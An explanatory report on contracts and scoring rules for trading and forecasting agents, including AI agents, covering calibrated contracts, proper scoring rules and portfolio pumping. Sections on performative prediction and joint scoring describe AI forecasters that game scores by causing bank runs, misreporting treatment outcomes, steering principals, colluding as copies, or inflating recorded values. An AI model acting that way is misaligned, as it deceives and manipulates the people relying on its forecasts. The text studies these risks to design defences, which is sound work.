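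Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, finds that the best contract is also linear for work in general, when the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions and judges each contract by its worst result over the unknown ones. Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, explain that a linear contract ties the agent's expected pay to the principal's expected payoff, whatever distribution of outcomes the agent chooses. This matters for trading, where the principal can't list every way to reshape a distribution with options.

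Carroll and Meng also study a simpler advantage of linear contracts. Each extra dollar of output earns the agent the same amount, so an agent that has had bad luck works as hard as one that has had good luck. In their model, the principal can do even better by paying nothing up to some level of output and a fixed share of any output beyond it. But their agent chooses only how hard to work. An agent that can also choose its risk would gamble, because that contract pays off like a call option.

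Carroll's agent never owes money, because it receives a share of everything it produces, measured from zero. A principal who applied the same rule to a portfolio with a 20% share would hand over 20% of the whole account, including the starting money. Chassang's reward avoids this by subtracting the default, but then the agent has to pay after a bad period, and many agents can't.

### Adjusting the amount the agent manages

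Chassang's calibrated contracts come close to the linear contract without ever charging the agent. After a loss, the agent loses future rewards, and for a time it also loses control of some or all of the money. The principal keeps two running totals:

- The overpayment is the sum of all rewards so far, minus the share α of the gains and losses on the money the agent actually managed.
- The missed gain is what the principal would have earned from the money it withheld from the agent. The principal adds this up over whichever recent stretch of time gives the largest sum, and counts it as zero if that sum is negative.

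While there is no overpayment, the agent manages the whole account, receives the share α of every gain and pays nothing for a loss. Once there is an overpayment, it receives nothing and manages only the fraction

λ = α × missed gain / (overpayment + α × missed gain)

of the account. It still proposes a portfolio for the whole account, so the principal can see what the rest would have earned.

The next table follows an account of $1 million with a share of 20%. All amounts are in thousands of dollars.

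| Period | Fraction managed | Gain of the proposed portfolio over the default | Reward | Overpayment afterwards | Missed gain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | +50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | −100 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0% | +40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 29% | +40 | 0 | 17.7 | 68.6 |
| 5 | 44% | +40 | 0 | 14.2 | 91.1 |

Under a linear contract, the agent would have owed 20 after the second period. Here it works off that debt by making gains for which it gets no reward. If its proposals had kept losing money from the third period on, it would have managed no money and the principal would have lost nothing more.

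This works in any market because of the rule's geometry. The overpayment and α times the missed gain can be drawn as the two short sides of a right triangle. At the start of the fourth period, these sides are 20 and 8. During the period, the first shrinks by 2.29 and the second grows by 5.71, and 20 × (−2.29) + 8 × 5.71 = 0, so the change is perpendicular to the long side. If the proposed portfolio had lost 40 instead, both changes would have had the opposite sign and the sum would still have been zero. By Pythagoras's theorem, the square of the long side therefore grows by no more than the square of one period's change. After N periods, both totals are at most proportional to √N, and the average error per period shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The argument doesn't rely on probabilities, so it holds even if returns follow no stable pattern or the agent's information becomes obsolete halfway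 through.

In the 2013 version of the theory, the overpayment is at most α × W × d × √N and the missed gain at most W × d × √N, where W is the amount invested and d is the largest possible one-period difference between the returns of two permitted portfolios. With $1 million, a d of 5% a day and 2,500 trading days (about ten years), the principal could overpay by up to $500,000 and miss gains of up to $2.5 million. Research that adds 2 points a year creates only $200,000 in that time. The proof guarantees very little for a single account over a realistic period, so the case for the contract depends on how it performs in less extreme conditions.

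The principal also has to offer the agent a larger share than under the linear contract, because the agent's incentives are only approximately right. If the linear contract uses a share α₀, the calibrated contract uses α₀ + η × (1 − α₀) for some small η. The principal's average return is then at least (1 − η) times its return under the linear contract, minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. This bound holds from any point onwards, even just after a large loss.

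### Simulations of the contract

Chassang simulated an agent that can pay 7.5 at the start for information that will add an average of 0.05 a day for 1,000 days, with a standard deviation of 1. A linear contract with a 15% share is just enough to make this worthwhile, since 0.15 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 7.5. The calibrated contract needed 30%, or 25% with 2,000 days and a cost of 15.

The larger share is necessary because an uninformed agent that can't owe money still earns something by gambling. In the simulation, such an agent chose a portfolio that lost 0.01 a day on average, with a standard deviation of 2, because holding the default would have earned it nothing. Calibrated contracts limited what the agent could earn this way, but didn't reduce it to zero within a few years of daily trading.

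Chassang also compared the contract with a high-water mark, which pays only for new record gains. Both gave the agent enough reason to buy the information at the start, but they differed after a long decline. Chassang chose a single simulated history to illustrate the difference. In it, the agent's proposed portfolios lost about 100 between day 400 and day 1,000, but the principal lost only about 30 because the calibrated contract had reduced the agent's part of the account. On day 1,000, the agent could buy new information for 3 that would be useful for another 1,000 days. This was worthwhile under the calibrated contract, but under the high-water mark the agent was so far below its record that it had little hope of another reward.

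Calibrated contracts have an advantage over even the linear contract when the agent trades badly for a period for reasons unrelated to its pay, such as a data error or a bribe to buy bad assets. A linear contract leaves the principal with its full share of the losses. Under a calibrated contract, the principal does almost as well as if the agent had held the default during every such period that ended in a loss. This holds even if the agent chooses the worst permitted portfolios during those periods.

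The linear contract also extends to several agents. They propose portfolios in a fixed order, and each sees the proposals before its own. The principal invests in the last proposal and pays each agent a share of the value its proposal adds over the previous one. An agent earns the same whether or not it helps those after it, whereas ranking agents gives them a reason to hide what they know from one another.

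### Why Foster and Young reach a different conclusion

Foster and Young argue that penalties also keep out skilled managers. Their argument assumes that those managers can invest their own savings at the same return they earn for the fund. A skilled manager with that option values early income much more than late income, so any delay or deposit is expensive. Chassang traces the disagreement to this assumption.

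Chassang assumes that the agent can't save privately, manages the same amount of money in every period, and values a dollar the same whenever it arrives. A skilled agent then loses little by waiting for rewards, so the principal can pay them only while the agent's total gain exceeds a hurdle. Skilled agents clear the hurdle in most periods, while unskilled agents expect too little reward to have a reason to apply. The hurdle makes the principal's shortfall somewhat larger, proportional to √(ln N / N) instead of 1/√N.

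Both results are correct under their own assumptions. A successful hedge fund manager can usually invest privately, so Foster and Young's assumptions probably fit that case better. Chassang's bounds also require a limit on how far the portfolio can fall behind the default in one period. Foster and Young's mimic can lose the whole fund in a day, so reducing its part of the account afterwards would be too late to prevent the loss.

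### Undoing the contract by trading less

So far we have assumed that the agent cares only about its average pay. A manager who dislikes risk can respond to a larger share by taking smaller positions. Suppose a manager with a 10% share has promising information and buys $400,000 of a stock. The manager's pay then rises and falls like a $40,000 investment. If the principal doubles the share to 20%, the manager can buy $200,000 of the stock and still have $40,000 at stake. In every outcome, its pay is the same as it was under the 10% share, so information is worth no more to it than before and it has no reason to work harder. The principal's stake, however, has fallen from $360,000 to $160,000.

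Gómez and Sharma (2003), in *Portfolio delegation under short-selling constraints*, give a short derivation. With effort e, a signal y about the stock's return and an aversion to risk a, the manager's best position is

θ = e × y / (a × α)

The manager's own stake is α × θ, so the share α cancels out. It also drops out of the equation for the manager's effort, which depends only on the manager's attitude to risk and the cost of effort.

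Stoughton (1993), in *Moral Hazard and the Portfolio Management Problem*, concluded that linear contracts lead to a serious lack of effort. Admati and Pfleiderer (1997), in *Does It All Add Up?*, found that paying a manager only for what they add to a benchmark doesn't help to induce effort, because the manager can add the benchmark to the position they would have taken anyway and leave their pay unchanged. They also found that commonly used benchmarks generally lead to the wrong portfolio for the investor.

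### Limits on holdings

The objection assumes that the manager can take a position of any size. Gómez and Sharma show that the share does affect effort once there is a limit on positions, even a loose one. A manager with a very strong signal then wants a larger position than the limit allows, and a larger share gives it a larger personal stake in the position it can take. In their calculations, the best share for the investor was always higher than the share that would only divide the risk efficiently. For their most cautious manager and tightest limit, it was about 42% instead of 11%, or more than 280% higher.

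This only partly answers the objection. In the same model, a manager with a limit always makes less effort than one without, whatever its share. The share matters because the limit reduces the value of good information, and a larger share restores part of that value. But most principals have other reasons to set limits. Gómez and Sharma cite a study in which about 70% of US mutual funds ruled out short selling and over 90% ruled out buying with borrowed money. They also cite evidence that the few funds with symmetric incentive fees performed better than other funds after adjusting for risk, though better managers may have been more willing to accept such fees.

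Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter (2009), in *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, derive the best contract without assuming that it is linear. Their manager receives a signal that may be informative or worthless, and effort raises the probability that it is informative. Both the investor and the manager have logarithmic utility, so both dislike risk. If the investor can see the signal but not the effort, the best fee is

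B × [R_P + k × (R_P − R_B)]

where R_P is what a dollar in the portfolio has grown to, R_B is the same for the benchmark, and B and k are constants. The manager thus receives a share of the portfolio plus a share of its excess return. The benchmark is the portfolio that the investor would choose without the signal, as in Chassang's contract, but here it is the best choice for someone who dislikes risk.

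The contract also specifies which portfolio the manager may hold after each signal. Without that restriction, the manager could cancel the extra exposure from the second term by investing more cautiously. Dybvig and colleagues therefore regard trading restrictions as essential to the contract.

Suppose B is 1.77% of a $100 account and k is 1. If the portfolio gains 15% and the benchmark gains 10%, the fee is 1.77 × (1.15 + 0.05) = $2.12. If the portfolio gains 5% and the benchmark still gains 10%, the fee is 1.77 × (1.05 − 0.05) = $1.77. These values of B and k come from a numerical example by Dybvig and colleagues.

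| What the investor can observe | Probability that the signal is informative | Benefit to an investor with $100, after fees |
|---|---|---|
| Effort and signal | 69% | $4.20 |
| Signal only | 50% | $1.50 |
| Neither | 35% | $0.60 |

An investor who can't see the manager's signal has another problem, because the manager can pretend that a strong signal was weak and hold a safer portfolio. Dybvig and colleagues compare this to "closet indexers", managers who charge for active management but stay close to the index. To prevent this, the contract has to pay extra for acting on extreme signals. Such a contract is risky to offer an agent that might have no information, and their model avoids this risk only because the investor knows the manager's ability from the start.

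Stoughton proposed a contract with a quadratic term, which he found could overcome the lack of effort. Dybvig and colleagues object that such contracts share risk poorly. They also argue that the proof that these contracts approach the ideal result for a nearly risk-neutral investor fails under a more reasonable measure of closeness. *Carrot and stick* defends benchmarks, finding that a symmetric fee tied to the right one can move the portfolio towards the investor's preferred level of risk and capture nearly all the value of the manager's information. But benchmarks may become less effective as incentives when all funds use them, according to research by Kashyap, Kovrijnykh, Li and Pavlova described in Chicago Booth's *Benchmarking fund managers pay can lower returns and raise fees*.

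### An agent whose effort is computation

These models describe human managers, so applying them to AI agents takes some inference. The scaling objection holds only if the agent dislikes risk. Training an agent to maximise its average reward trains it to be risk-neutral, and a risk-neutral agent has no reason to shrink its positions when its share rises. It would take the largest permitted position whenever it expected to beat the default. Limits on holdings would still be necessary, but their purpose would be to protect a cautious principal rather than to encourage effort.

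Current agents may not behave like this. Many are general-purpose language models that follow a prompt, and nobody has trained them on a share of the gains. Wang's agents kept more than half of their money out of stocks when the market fell in 2022, which could reflect caution, a forecast or a habit learned from text. A contract described in a prompt may not affect such a model the way pay affects a manager.

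Computation has the advantage that the principal can measure it, whereas nobody can measure how hard a fund manager thinks. The principal can therefore deduct its cost c before calculating the share:

π = α × (w − w⁰ − c)

In the earlier example, an agent with a 10% share skipped research that cost 1 and would have added 8. With this formula, it expects 0.1 × (8 − 1) = 0.7 from the research, so it does it. Any positive share gives the same result, because the reward is a fixed fraction of the principal's net gain. If the developer leaves the cost out of the formula, the agent gains by spending 10 on computation to add 8. Including the cost means that wasting computation lowers the agent's reward, though it doesn't ensure that the agent uses computation well.

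A developer can also test how an agent responds to several reward formulas before choosing one, which is expensive with human managers. *Robust Contracts* (Antic and Georgiadis, 2025) studies a principal who has results from such tests but doesn't know what else the agent could do. The contract with the best worst case for the principal mixes the tested formulas with a linear contract that gives the agent the whole gain. If the principal has tested only one formula, it should keep that one.

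Limited liability matters little in training, where the developer can make rewards negative and so use the linear contract directly. After deployment, a user can still apply the part of Chassang's rule that adjusts the account, by giving the agent less money to manage after losses and more when the portfolios it proposes do well. The agent has no savings to invest, which fits Chassang's assumptions better than Foster and Young's. But the company that sells the agent does have savings, so if the agent can beat the market, the company can trade with its own money and has the same reason as Foster and Young's skilled manager to refuse a large deposit.

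## Scoring the agent's forecasts of a continuous outcome

A principal can take away the agent's leverage and options by not letting it trade. Instead, the agent states how likely each possible return is, and the principal scores this forecast after seeing the actual return.

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. Let S(P, Q) be the expected score of an agent that reports the distribution P but believes Q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if

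S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q)

for all P and Q, so that no report has a better expected score than the truth. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse.

### Three proper scores

Three common rules for continuous outcomes are given here as penalties, so lower is better. In each, x is the outcome.

- The logarithmic score is −ln p(x), where p(x) is the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome.
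- The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy. F(y) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than y, and 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 if y is at least x and 0 otherwise.
- The quantile score applies to a single number r, which the agent expects the outcome to fall below with probability α. The penalty is α × (x − r) if the outcome is above r and (1 − α) × (r − x) if it is below.

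Suppose two agents forecast next month's return on a stock index. Both report a bell curve with an average of 1%, but one curve has a standard deviation of 4% and the other 2%. Their 5% quantiles are therefore −5.6% and −2.3%. The table shows the penalty for the wide forecast first and the narrow one second.

| Penalty (wide / narrow) | Return of +2% | Return of −5% | Average if the true standard deviation is 4% |
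|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 2.34 / 1.74 | 3.43 / 6.11 | 2.81 / 3.61 |
| CRPS | 1.03 / 0.66 | 3.98 / 4.87 | 2.26 / 2.44 |
| Quantile score, α = 5% | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.03 / 2.57 | 0.41 / 0.63 |

The narrow forecast scores better in an ordinary month and worse in a bad one. On average, the correct, wide forecast scores better under all three rules.

The quantile score is the simplest example of why a truthful report is best. If the agent raises r slightly, its penalty falls at the rate α when the outcome is above r and rises at the rate 1 − α when it is below. These effects cancel when the agent believes the outcome will be below r with probability α. The CRPS adds up a squared error for every threshold y, and each error is lowest on average when F(y) is the agent's true probability. For proper rules in general, Gneiting and Raftery use a tangent argument like the one behind the MPPM.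 The honest agent's expected score is a convex function of its beliefs, and the expected score of any other report lies on a tangent below that curve.

### Error measures that reward the wrong answer

The obvious rule of rewarding the agent with the density p(x) itself, without the logarithm, would lead it to claim near-certainty about forecasts that were often wrong. Gneiting and Raftery tested this linear score and several proper ones on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Five weather simulations gave each forecast its centre and spread, and the test was to find the multiple of that spread that gave the best score. Actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread. The CRPS was best at a multiple of 1.62 and the logarithmic score at 2.41, but the linear score was best at 0.05, which makes the spread far smaller than the actual errors.

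Even a proper scoring rule can fail if it doesn't fit the data. In a 2005 forecasting challenge, some targets could take only certain values, and the logarithmic score encouraged entrants to put artificially high density on those values. Share prices move in whole cents, so an agent could do the same by putting a narrow spike of density at every cent. The CRPS doesn't reward this, because it uses cumulative probabilities.

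Many principals ask for only one number, usually without saying whether they want the average, the median or something else. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. A statistician who knows the process forecasts each day's true average, while a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The pessimist has the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and a percentage error about 18 times smaller.

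The median forecast minimizes expected absolute error, but for this asset the median is 0.455 times the average. Switching to the median lowers the statistician's absolute error to 0.86. Percentage error is a worse measure, because the best forecast for this asset is then as close to zero as possible. In three business surveys that Gneiting cites, 44% to 52% of respondents used it. Forecasting the average minimizes expected squared error, and the statistician wins on that measure with 5.07 against 7.61.

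For some quantities, no error measure ensures that an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its true estimate. Gneiting shows that conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in, for example, the worst 5% of months, is one of these quantities. A principal who wants to know the size of rare losses can ask the agent to forecast the whole distribution and calculate conditional value-at-risk from that.

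### Paying for research

A proper rule makes the agent report what it believes, but it may pay almost as much for a guess as for a researched forecast. Suppose an event has a 50% chance on public information, and research would move the agent's estimate to 40% or 60% with equal probability. The principal can pay at most $100. A quadratic rule pays

$100 × [1 − (θ − r)²]

where r is the forecast and θ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Without research, the agent reports 50% and receives $75. With research it expects $76, so it won't do research that costs more than $1.

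In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the proper rule that makes this difference as large as possible within a fixed range of payments. In this example, the agent only has to say whether the chance is above or below 50%. It receives $100 if it answers "above" and the event happens, or if it answers "below" and the event doesn't happen. It expects $50 without research and $60 with it, so the gain from research is now $10, ten times as large as before.

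The rule also works for a continuous outcome. If returns range from −20% to +20%, "above" can pay $0 at −20%, $100 at +20%, and proportional amounts in between. The agent then makes a fixed-size bet on the direction, but it earns the same whether it reports 51% or 90%. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule makes the payment depend on the exact probability reported.

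The principal needs to know the average forecast on public information to set the dividing line. Without it, the quadratic rule is a reasonable choice. When payments are between 0 and 1 and the best rule creates a gain of c, the quadratic rule creates a gain of at least c². Li and colleagues prove that no single rule can guarantee more than 32c² for every starting belief.

An agent may also choose how much research to do. In *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989), an agent forecasts an average and pays a constant cost for each unit of precision, and the principal can verify neither the cost nor the precision. Suppose that h units at a cost of c each reduce the agent's expected squared error to 1/h, and that the principal charges b for each unit of squared error. The agent minimises b/h + c × h, so it chooses h = √(b/c). This is the right precision if b equals the principal's loss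 from each unit of squared error. If b is a quarter of that loss, the agent chooses half the right precision. Osband also finds that having agents compete is usually much more valuable than letting them choose a contract that suits their expertise.

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) study an agent that predicts a coin flip and can first pay a fixed amount per flip to practise on the coin. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, they derive an index of how large an error each proper rule leaves, and find the rule with the lowest index. With the quadratic rule above and a coin whose bias could be anything, the first practice flip raises the expected payment by $2.78 and the tenth by 13 cents. If each flip costs 1 cent and the agent fixes the number in advance, it makes 39 flips. Li and colleagues note that when flips are almost free, the agent learns nearly everything under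 any of these rules, so the choice of rule matters less than in their own model.

When there are many questions, averaging the scores can remove most of the agent's incentive to research them. Suppose an agent studies 20 companies and has a 1 in 20 chance, for each one, of learning for certain whether profits will beat a forecast. If the principal averages the scores on 20 above-or-below bets, the study raises the expected payment by $2.50. If the principal instead scores only one company, which the agent chooses after its research, the study raises the expected payment by $32, because the agent has a 64% chance of finding at least one certain answer.

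This works if the agent studies all the companies together. If it can study them one at a time, it has a reason to stop after the first answer it is certain of. According to Li and colleagues, a follow-up study therefore uses a threshold rule, which requires several correct predictions. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) analyses such rules.

### Subtracting what the public already knows

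An agent can score well by copying a good public forecast. To avoid rewarding this, the principal can set the agent's reward to the public forecast's penalty minus the agent's own, so that a copy earns zero. This doesn't change which report is best, as long as the public forecast is fixed before the agent reports. The public forecast plays the same role as the default portfolio in Chassang's contract.

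Suppose a market price implies a 20% chance of an event and the agent reports 30%. Under the logarithmic score, the agent gains ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 relative to the market if the event happens and loses 0.13 if it doesn't. Its expected gain is 0.028 if 30% is correct, and its expected loss is 0.026 if 20% is correct. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes a market scoring rule, which applies this to a series of agents. Each agent updates the current forecast, and its reward is the improvement in score over the previous forecast.

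A market price is a poor baseline if it contains a risk premium. In the made-up market that illustrated the Sharpe ratio, prices imply a 20% chance of a crash, but the true probability is 10%. An agent that does no research and just reports the true long-run frequencies of booms, ordinary years and crashes outscores the prices by an average of 0.052 a year. The baseline should therefore be the best forecast from all public information, including past frequencies.

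The principal should also subtract the baseline rather than divide by it. Meteorologists often use skill scores, which divide the improvement over a reference forecast by the greatest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For squared errors, though, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible when there are many independent forecasts.

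Subtracting the public forecast's penalty matters even more when the agent chooses its questions. A perfect bell-curve forecast has an average CRPS penalty of 0.56 times the standard deviation. That is 0.28 points for a bond fund with a monthly standard deviation of 0.5%, but 4.5 points for a stock with one of 8%. An agent scored on its average penalty would therefore answer only questions about bond funds. With the subtraction, an uninformed agent expects to score zero on either question, and an informed one chooses questions on which it thinks the public forecast is wrong. A principal who needs answers to particular questions still has to assign them.

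### Forecasts that change the outcome

McCarthy's 1956 theory of proper scoring rules assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. A forecast that many investors read can violate this assumption.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money if the forecast alarms them. If the AI announces a probability p, the actual probability becomes

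f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

A forecast p is honest if f(p) = p, meaning that a run happens with the probability the AI announced. This is true at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under squared-error scoring, the expected penalty is 0.09 for announcing 10% or 90% and 0.24 for announcing 60%. The expected penalty is lowest, at 0.054, when the AI announces that a run is certain, because the run then happens with a probability of 94.6%. The AI would therefore get a better score by causing a run than by honestly forecasting a 10% chance of one.

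Proper scoring rules give better scores for outcomes that are easier to predict. If an agent's forecast could halve the volatility of a price, it would also halve the agent's expected CRPS penalty. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where only one forecast is honest and a dishonest one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest.

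If there are only two outcomes, the principal can make the forecast error as small as desired with rules whose stakes rise exponentially with the probability. But the principal might then have to pay millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and only a few cents for accuracy near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with a very small error has this problem. With three or more outcomes, and therefore with a continuous outcome, no proper rule can reduce the error below a minimum that grows with the agent's influence. In 948 simulations with five outcomes and the quadratic rule, the average distance between the reported and actual probabilities was 0.10, about the distance produced by moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

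An accurate forecast can still be manipulative. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, 80% is the only honest forecast, but a report near zero scores best. After such a report, the event almost never happens, so the report is nearly correct, and a principal who checked only its accuracy would see little wrong.

One solution is to choose each new forecast as if the outcome probabilities from the previous forecast were fixed. In the bank example, this process ends at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. The final forecast is honest, and the AI hasn't chosen it for its score, but the starting point still determines whether the bank is likely to fail. For yes-or-no events, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model with audits.

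### Two forecasters with opposite scores

The principal could also ask the agent to forecast the outcome under each possible action. A forecast influences the outcome mainly through people's reactions to it, so specifying the reaction in advance removes most of the influence. But the agent can then influence which action the principal chooses.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes intensive care patients who have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If an AI reports both numbers honestly, the patients receive the care and the AI expects a logarithmic penalty of 0.50. If it claims that extra care would raise mortality to 95%, the hospital withholds the care. The AI is then scored only on its honest 90% forecast, with an expected penalty of 0.33, and its false 95% forecast is never tested because no patient receives the care.

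Hudson proposes using two agents and scoring each by the other's penalty minus its own. For each action, the principal believes the more favourable of the two forecasts. Suppose one agent claims 95% mortality with extra care and the other honestly reports 20%. The hospital, as principal, believes the 20% and gives the care, so the honest agent scores 1.91 on average and the liar scores −1.91. If both are honest, each expects a score of zero whatever the hospital does, so neither can gain by steering it towards an action whose outcome is easy to predict. Hudson proves that the principal takes the best action in every equilibrium, and that among rules that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can guarantee this.

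Hudson tested the idea with neural networks in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained on an ordinary score learned to steer the principal. Their average accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the value of the principal's decisions stopped improving early. With zero-sum scores, both accuracy and the value of decisions kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it.

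The theory assumes that both agents have the same information, and the environment was very simple. If both agents are copies of one model, they might tell the same lie, since their rewards always add up to zero and they lose nothing in total by doing so. In theory, each could gain by exposing the other, but copies that reason alike might not try. Zero-sum scores also give each agent a reason to hide information from the other, as rankings do.

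### Giving the adviser a share

Oesterheld and Conitzer study a single expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result. The principal always follows the recommendation. If the principal scores the forecast with the quadratic rule, the expert has a reason to recommend the action whose result is easiest to predict. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and a bad action has only one. Under a version of the rule where a perfect forecast scores 1, the expert gets 0.1 for honestly recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

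"Decision Scoring Rules" proves that if a scoring rule never discourages an expert from giving the best recommendation, it can reward honesty about only the recommendation's expected value to the principal. It can't also reward an honest estimate of the variance or the chance of a crash. All such rules amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

For example, the principal could sell claims that each pay 1% of the profit, and let the expert buy any fraction of a claim. The price per claim starts at zero and rises continuously, by $10,000 for each whole claim the expert buys. An expert that expects a profit of $3 million values a claim at $30,000, so it buys until the price reaches that level. It ends up with three claims, which cost $45,000 in total, and expects to receive $90,000. The number of claims it buys reveals its forecast. If it knows a plan with an expected profit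 of $4 million, it can buy four claims and expect to gain $80,000 instead of $45,000, so it recommends that plan.

This again leads to Chassang's linear contract, because a share in the result is the only reward that doesn't distort advice. The expert must be able to pay for its shares and bear a loss, and the shares must pay according to what the principal values. A principal who fears crashes would have to offer shares in a measure that penalises crashes. Hudson's method doesn't require the principal to put a value on every outcome, but it needs a second agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when there are several experts, the principal mustn't let them sell shares short, since an expert could then profit from the project's failure.

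### Forecast scores and portfolio returns

In some markets, a portfolio return is also a forecast score. Suppose an agent can buy a claim on every outcome and divides its money in proportion to its probabilities. In the three-outcome market, it puts 30% into claims on a boom, which cost 20 cents per dollar of payoff. If a boom occurs, its money grows by a factor of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The logarithm of that factor equals the market's logarithmic penalty minus the agent's.

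Forecasts of an average return also carry as much information as a matching position. Suppose an agent forecasts that a stock will do m points better than the public forecast, and it actually does x points better. The agent's advantage in squared error is

x² − (x − m)² = 2mx − m²

If the agent had instead bought m units of the stock, it would have gained m × x. The score is twice that gain minus an amount that doesn't depend on the outcome, so the score and the gain separate skilled from unskilled agents equally well.

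Forecasts can show knowledge that a stock portfolio barely uses. Suppose the public forecast gives a stock a monthly standard deviation of 6%, and the agent correctly says 4%. The agent's logarithmic score will beat the public forecast's by 0.13 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.39. After 38 independent forecasts, the average difference would typically be two standard errors above zero. An agent that correctly predicts average returns a tenth of a standard deviation above the public forecast would need about 400 months of portfolio returns to reach two standard errors. The principal can also ask for forecasts of things nobody trades, such as a company's costs.

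Forecast scores are harder than returns to game through risk-taking, but a short record can still miss a rare loss. Suppose fund B sells crash insurance and has a 1 in 60 chance of a crash each month. Under the logarithmic score, an agent that puts this chance at 0.01% scores 0.017 higher than an honest forecaster in each month without a crash and 5.1 lower in a month with one. The dishonest agent looks better in the 36% of five-year records that contain no crash. But its gain is capped at about 0.017 a month, even if it calls a crash impossible, whereas fund B can double its profits by doubling its positions.

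The CRPS does much less to discourage an agent from ignoring crashes. Fund B's return is 30 points lower in a crash than in a normal month, yet a forecast that ignores crashes completely raises the average CRPS penalty by only 0.008 points a month. A principal who cares about crashes should use the logarithmic score or give more weight to large losses in the CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery show that the CRPS can be weighted this way and remain proper.

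Portfolio returns test whether information is worth money, whereas an agent can earn excellent scores for forecasts that would never change an investment decision. Rewarding one agent for both its profits and its forecasts of those profits would give it a reason to choose predictable investments over better ones. It is safer to pay the trading agent only a share of the result and have a separate agent, with no influence on the trades, forecast the risks.

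## Measuring an outcome that the agent can influence

A share of the result gives an agent the right incentive only if the recorded result is the real one. With a 20% share, an agent that adds $200,000 to the recorded value of an account earns $40,000, whether it found a better investment or only changed the number. Benchmarks, the MPPM and proper scoring rules all rely on the assumption that the recorded outcome is true and outside the agent's control. Fund managers have found several ways to violate this assumption, some of which leave every recorded number technically correct.

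### Buying shares just before the close

US mutual funds generally value their holdings at the last price of the day. Suppose an agent holds 1 million shares of a small company at $10 each. Just before the market closes on the last day of the year, it buys another 5,000 shares at an average of $10.10, which pushes the price up to $10.20. This purchase of about $50,000 raises the recorded value of the account by about $200,000. The next morning the price returns to $10. The agent has lost $500 of the principal's money, but the year's return looks 2 percentage points better.

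A linear contract that continues into the new year cancels this gain, because the agent bears its share of the next day's fall. The trick works if scoring stops that evening, or if one period matters more than the next, as it does with a yearly bonus or a ranking. Tests of AI trading agents usually end on a fixed date, so they would not record the fall. Backtests can't show whether an agent would do this, since past prices don't respond to its orders. A live account of $10,000 is too small to move the price of a large stock, though it might move prices in a thinly traded prediction market.

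In *Leaning for the Tape*, Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues (2002) looked for this practice, known as portfolio pumping, among US stock funds. They used daily indexes of nine types of fund from 1992 to 2000, and daily returns of 2,829 individual funds from 1985 to 1997. If managers push prices up on the last day of a quarter, funds should beat the market that day and trail it the next. On the last trading day of the year, 80% of funds beat the S&P 500, and on the following trading day 37% did. For the other three quarters, the figures were 62% and 40%.

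The effect was largest in funds that held small companies, whose prices are easiest to move. Funds that bought small growth companies gained an extra 1.74 points on the last day of the year and lost 0.96 points the next day. The last-day gains for all four quarters added up to 4.35 points a year.

Other explanations fit the pattern less well. Investors sell losing stocks for tax reasons before the end of the year, so that can't explain the effect in March, June and September. Monthly pension contributions would affect every month-end, but ordinary month-ends showed little effect. The timing within the day also points to pumping. Shares of the smallest fifth of companies rose by an extra 1.12% in the last half-hour of the year, and the number of trades then was 17% above normal.

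Carhart and colleagues found that the funds already doing best rose the most on the last day of the year. The top 5% beat the index by an average of 1.11 points that day, compared with 0.62 for the rest. New money flows disproportionately to the top of the ranking, so a manager near the top gains most from an extra point. They found no sign that managers just short of the index were pushing their returns above it: of 15,541 yearly fund returns, 86 were 0.1 points below the S&P 500 and 74 were 0.1 points above.

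The researchers couldn't see who placed the orders. But the stocks that top funds held were inflated by about 0.25% more than other stocks of similar size and recent performance, which suggests that fund managers caused at least part of the effect. A fund that does nothing wrong can also benefit if it holds the same stocks as a fund that pumps them.

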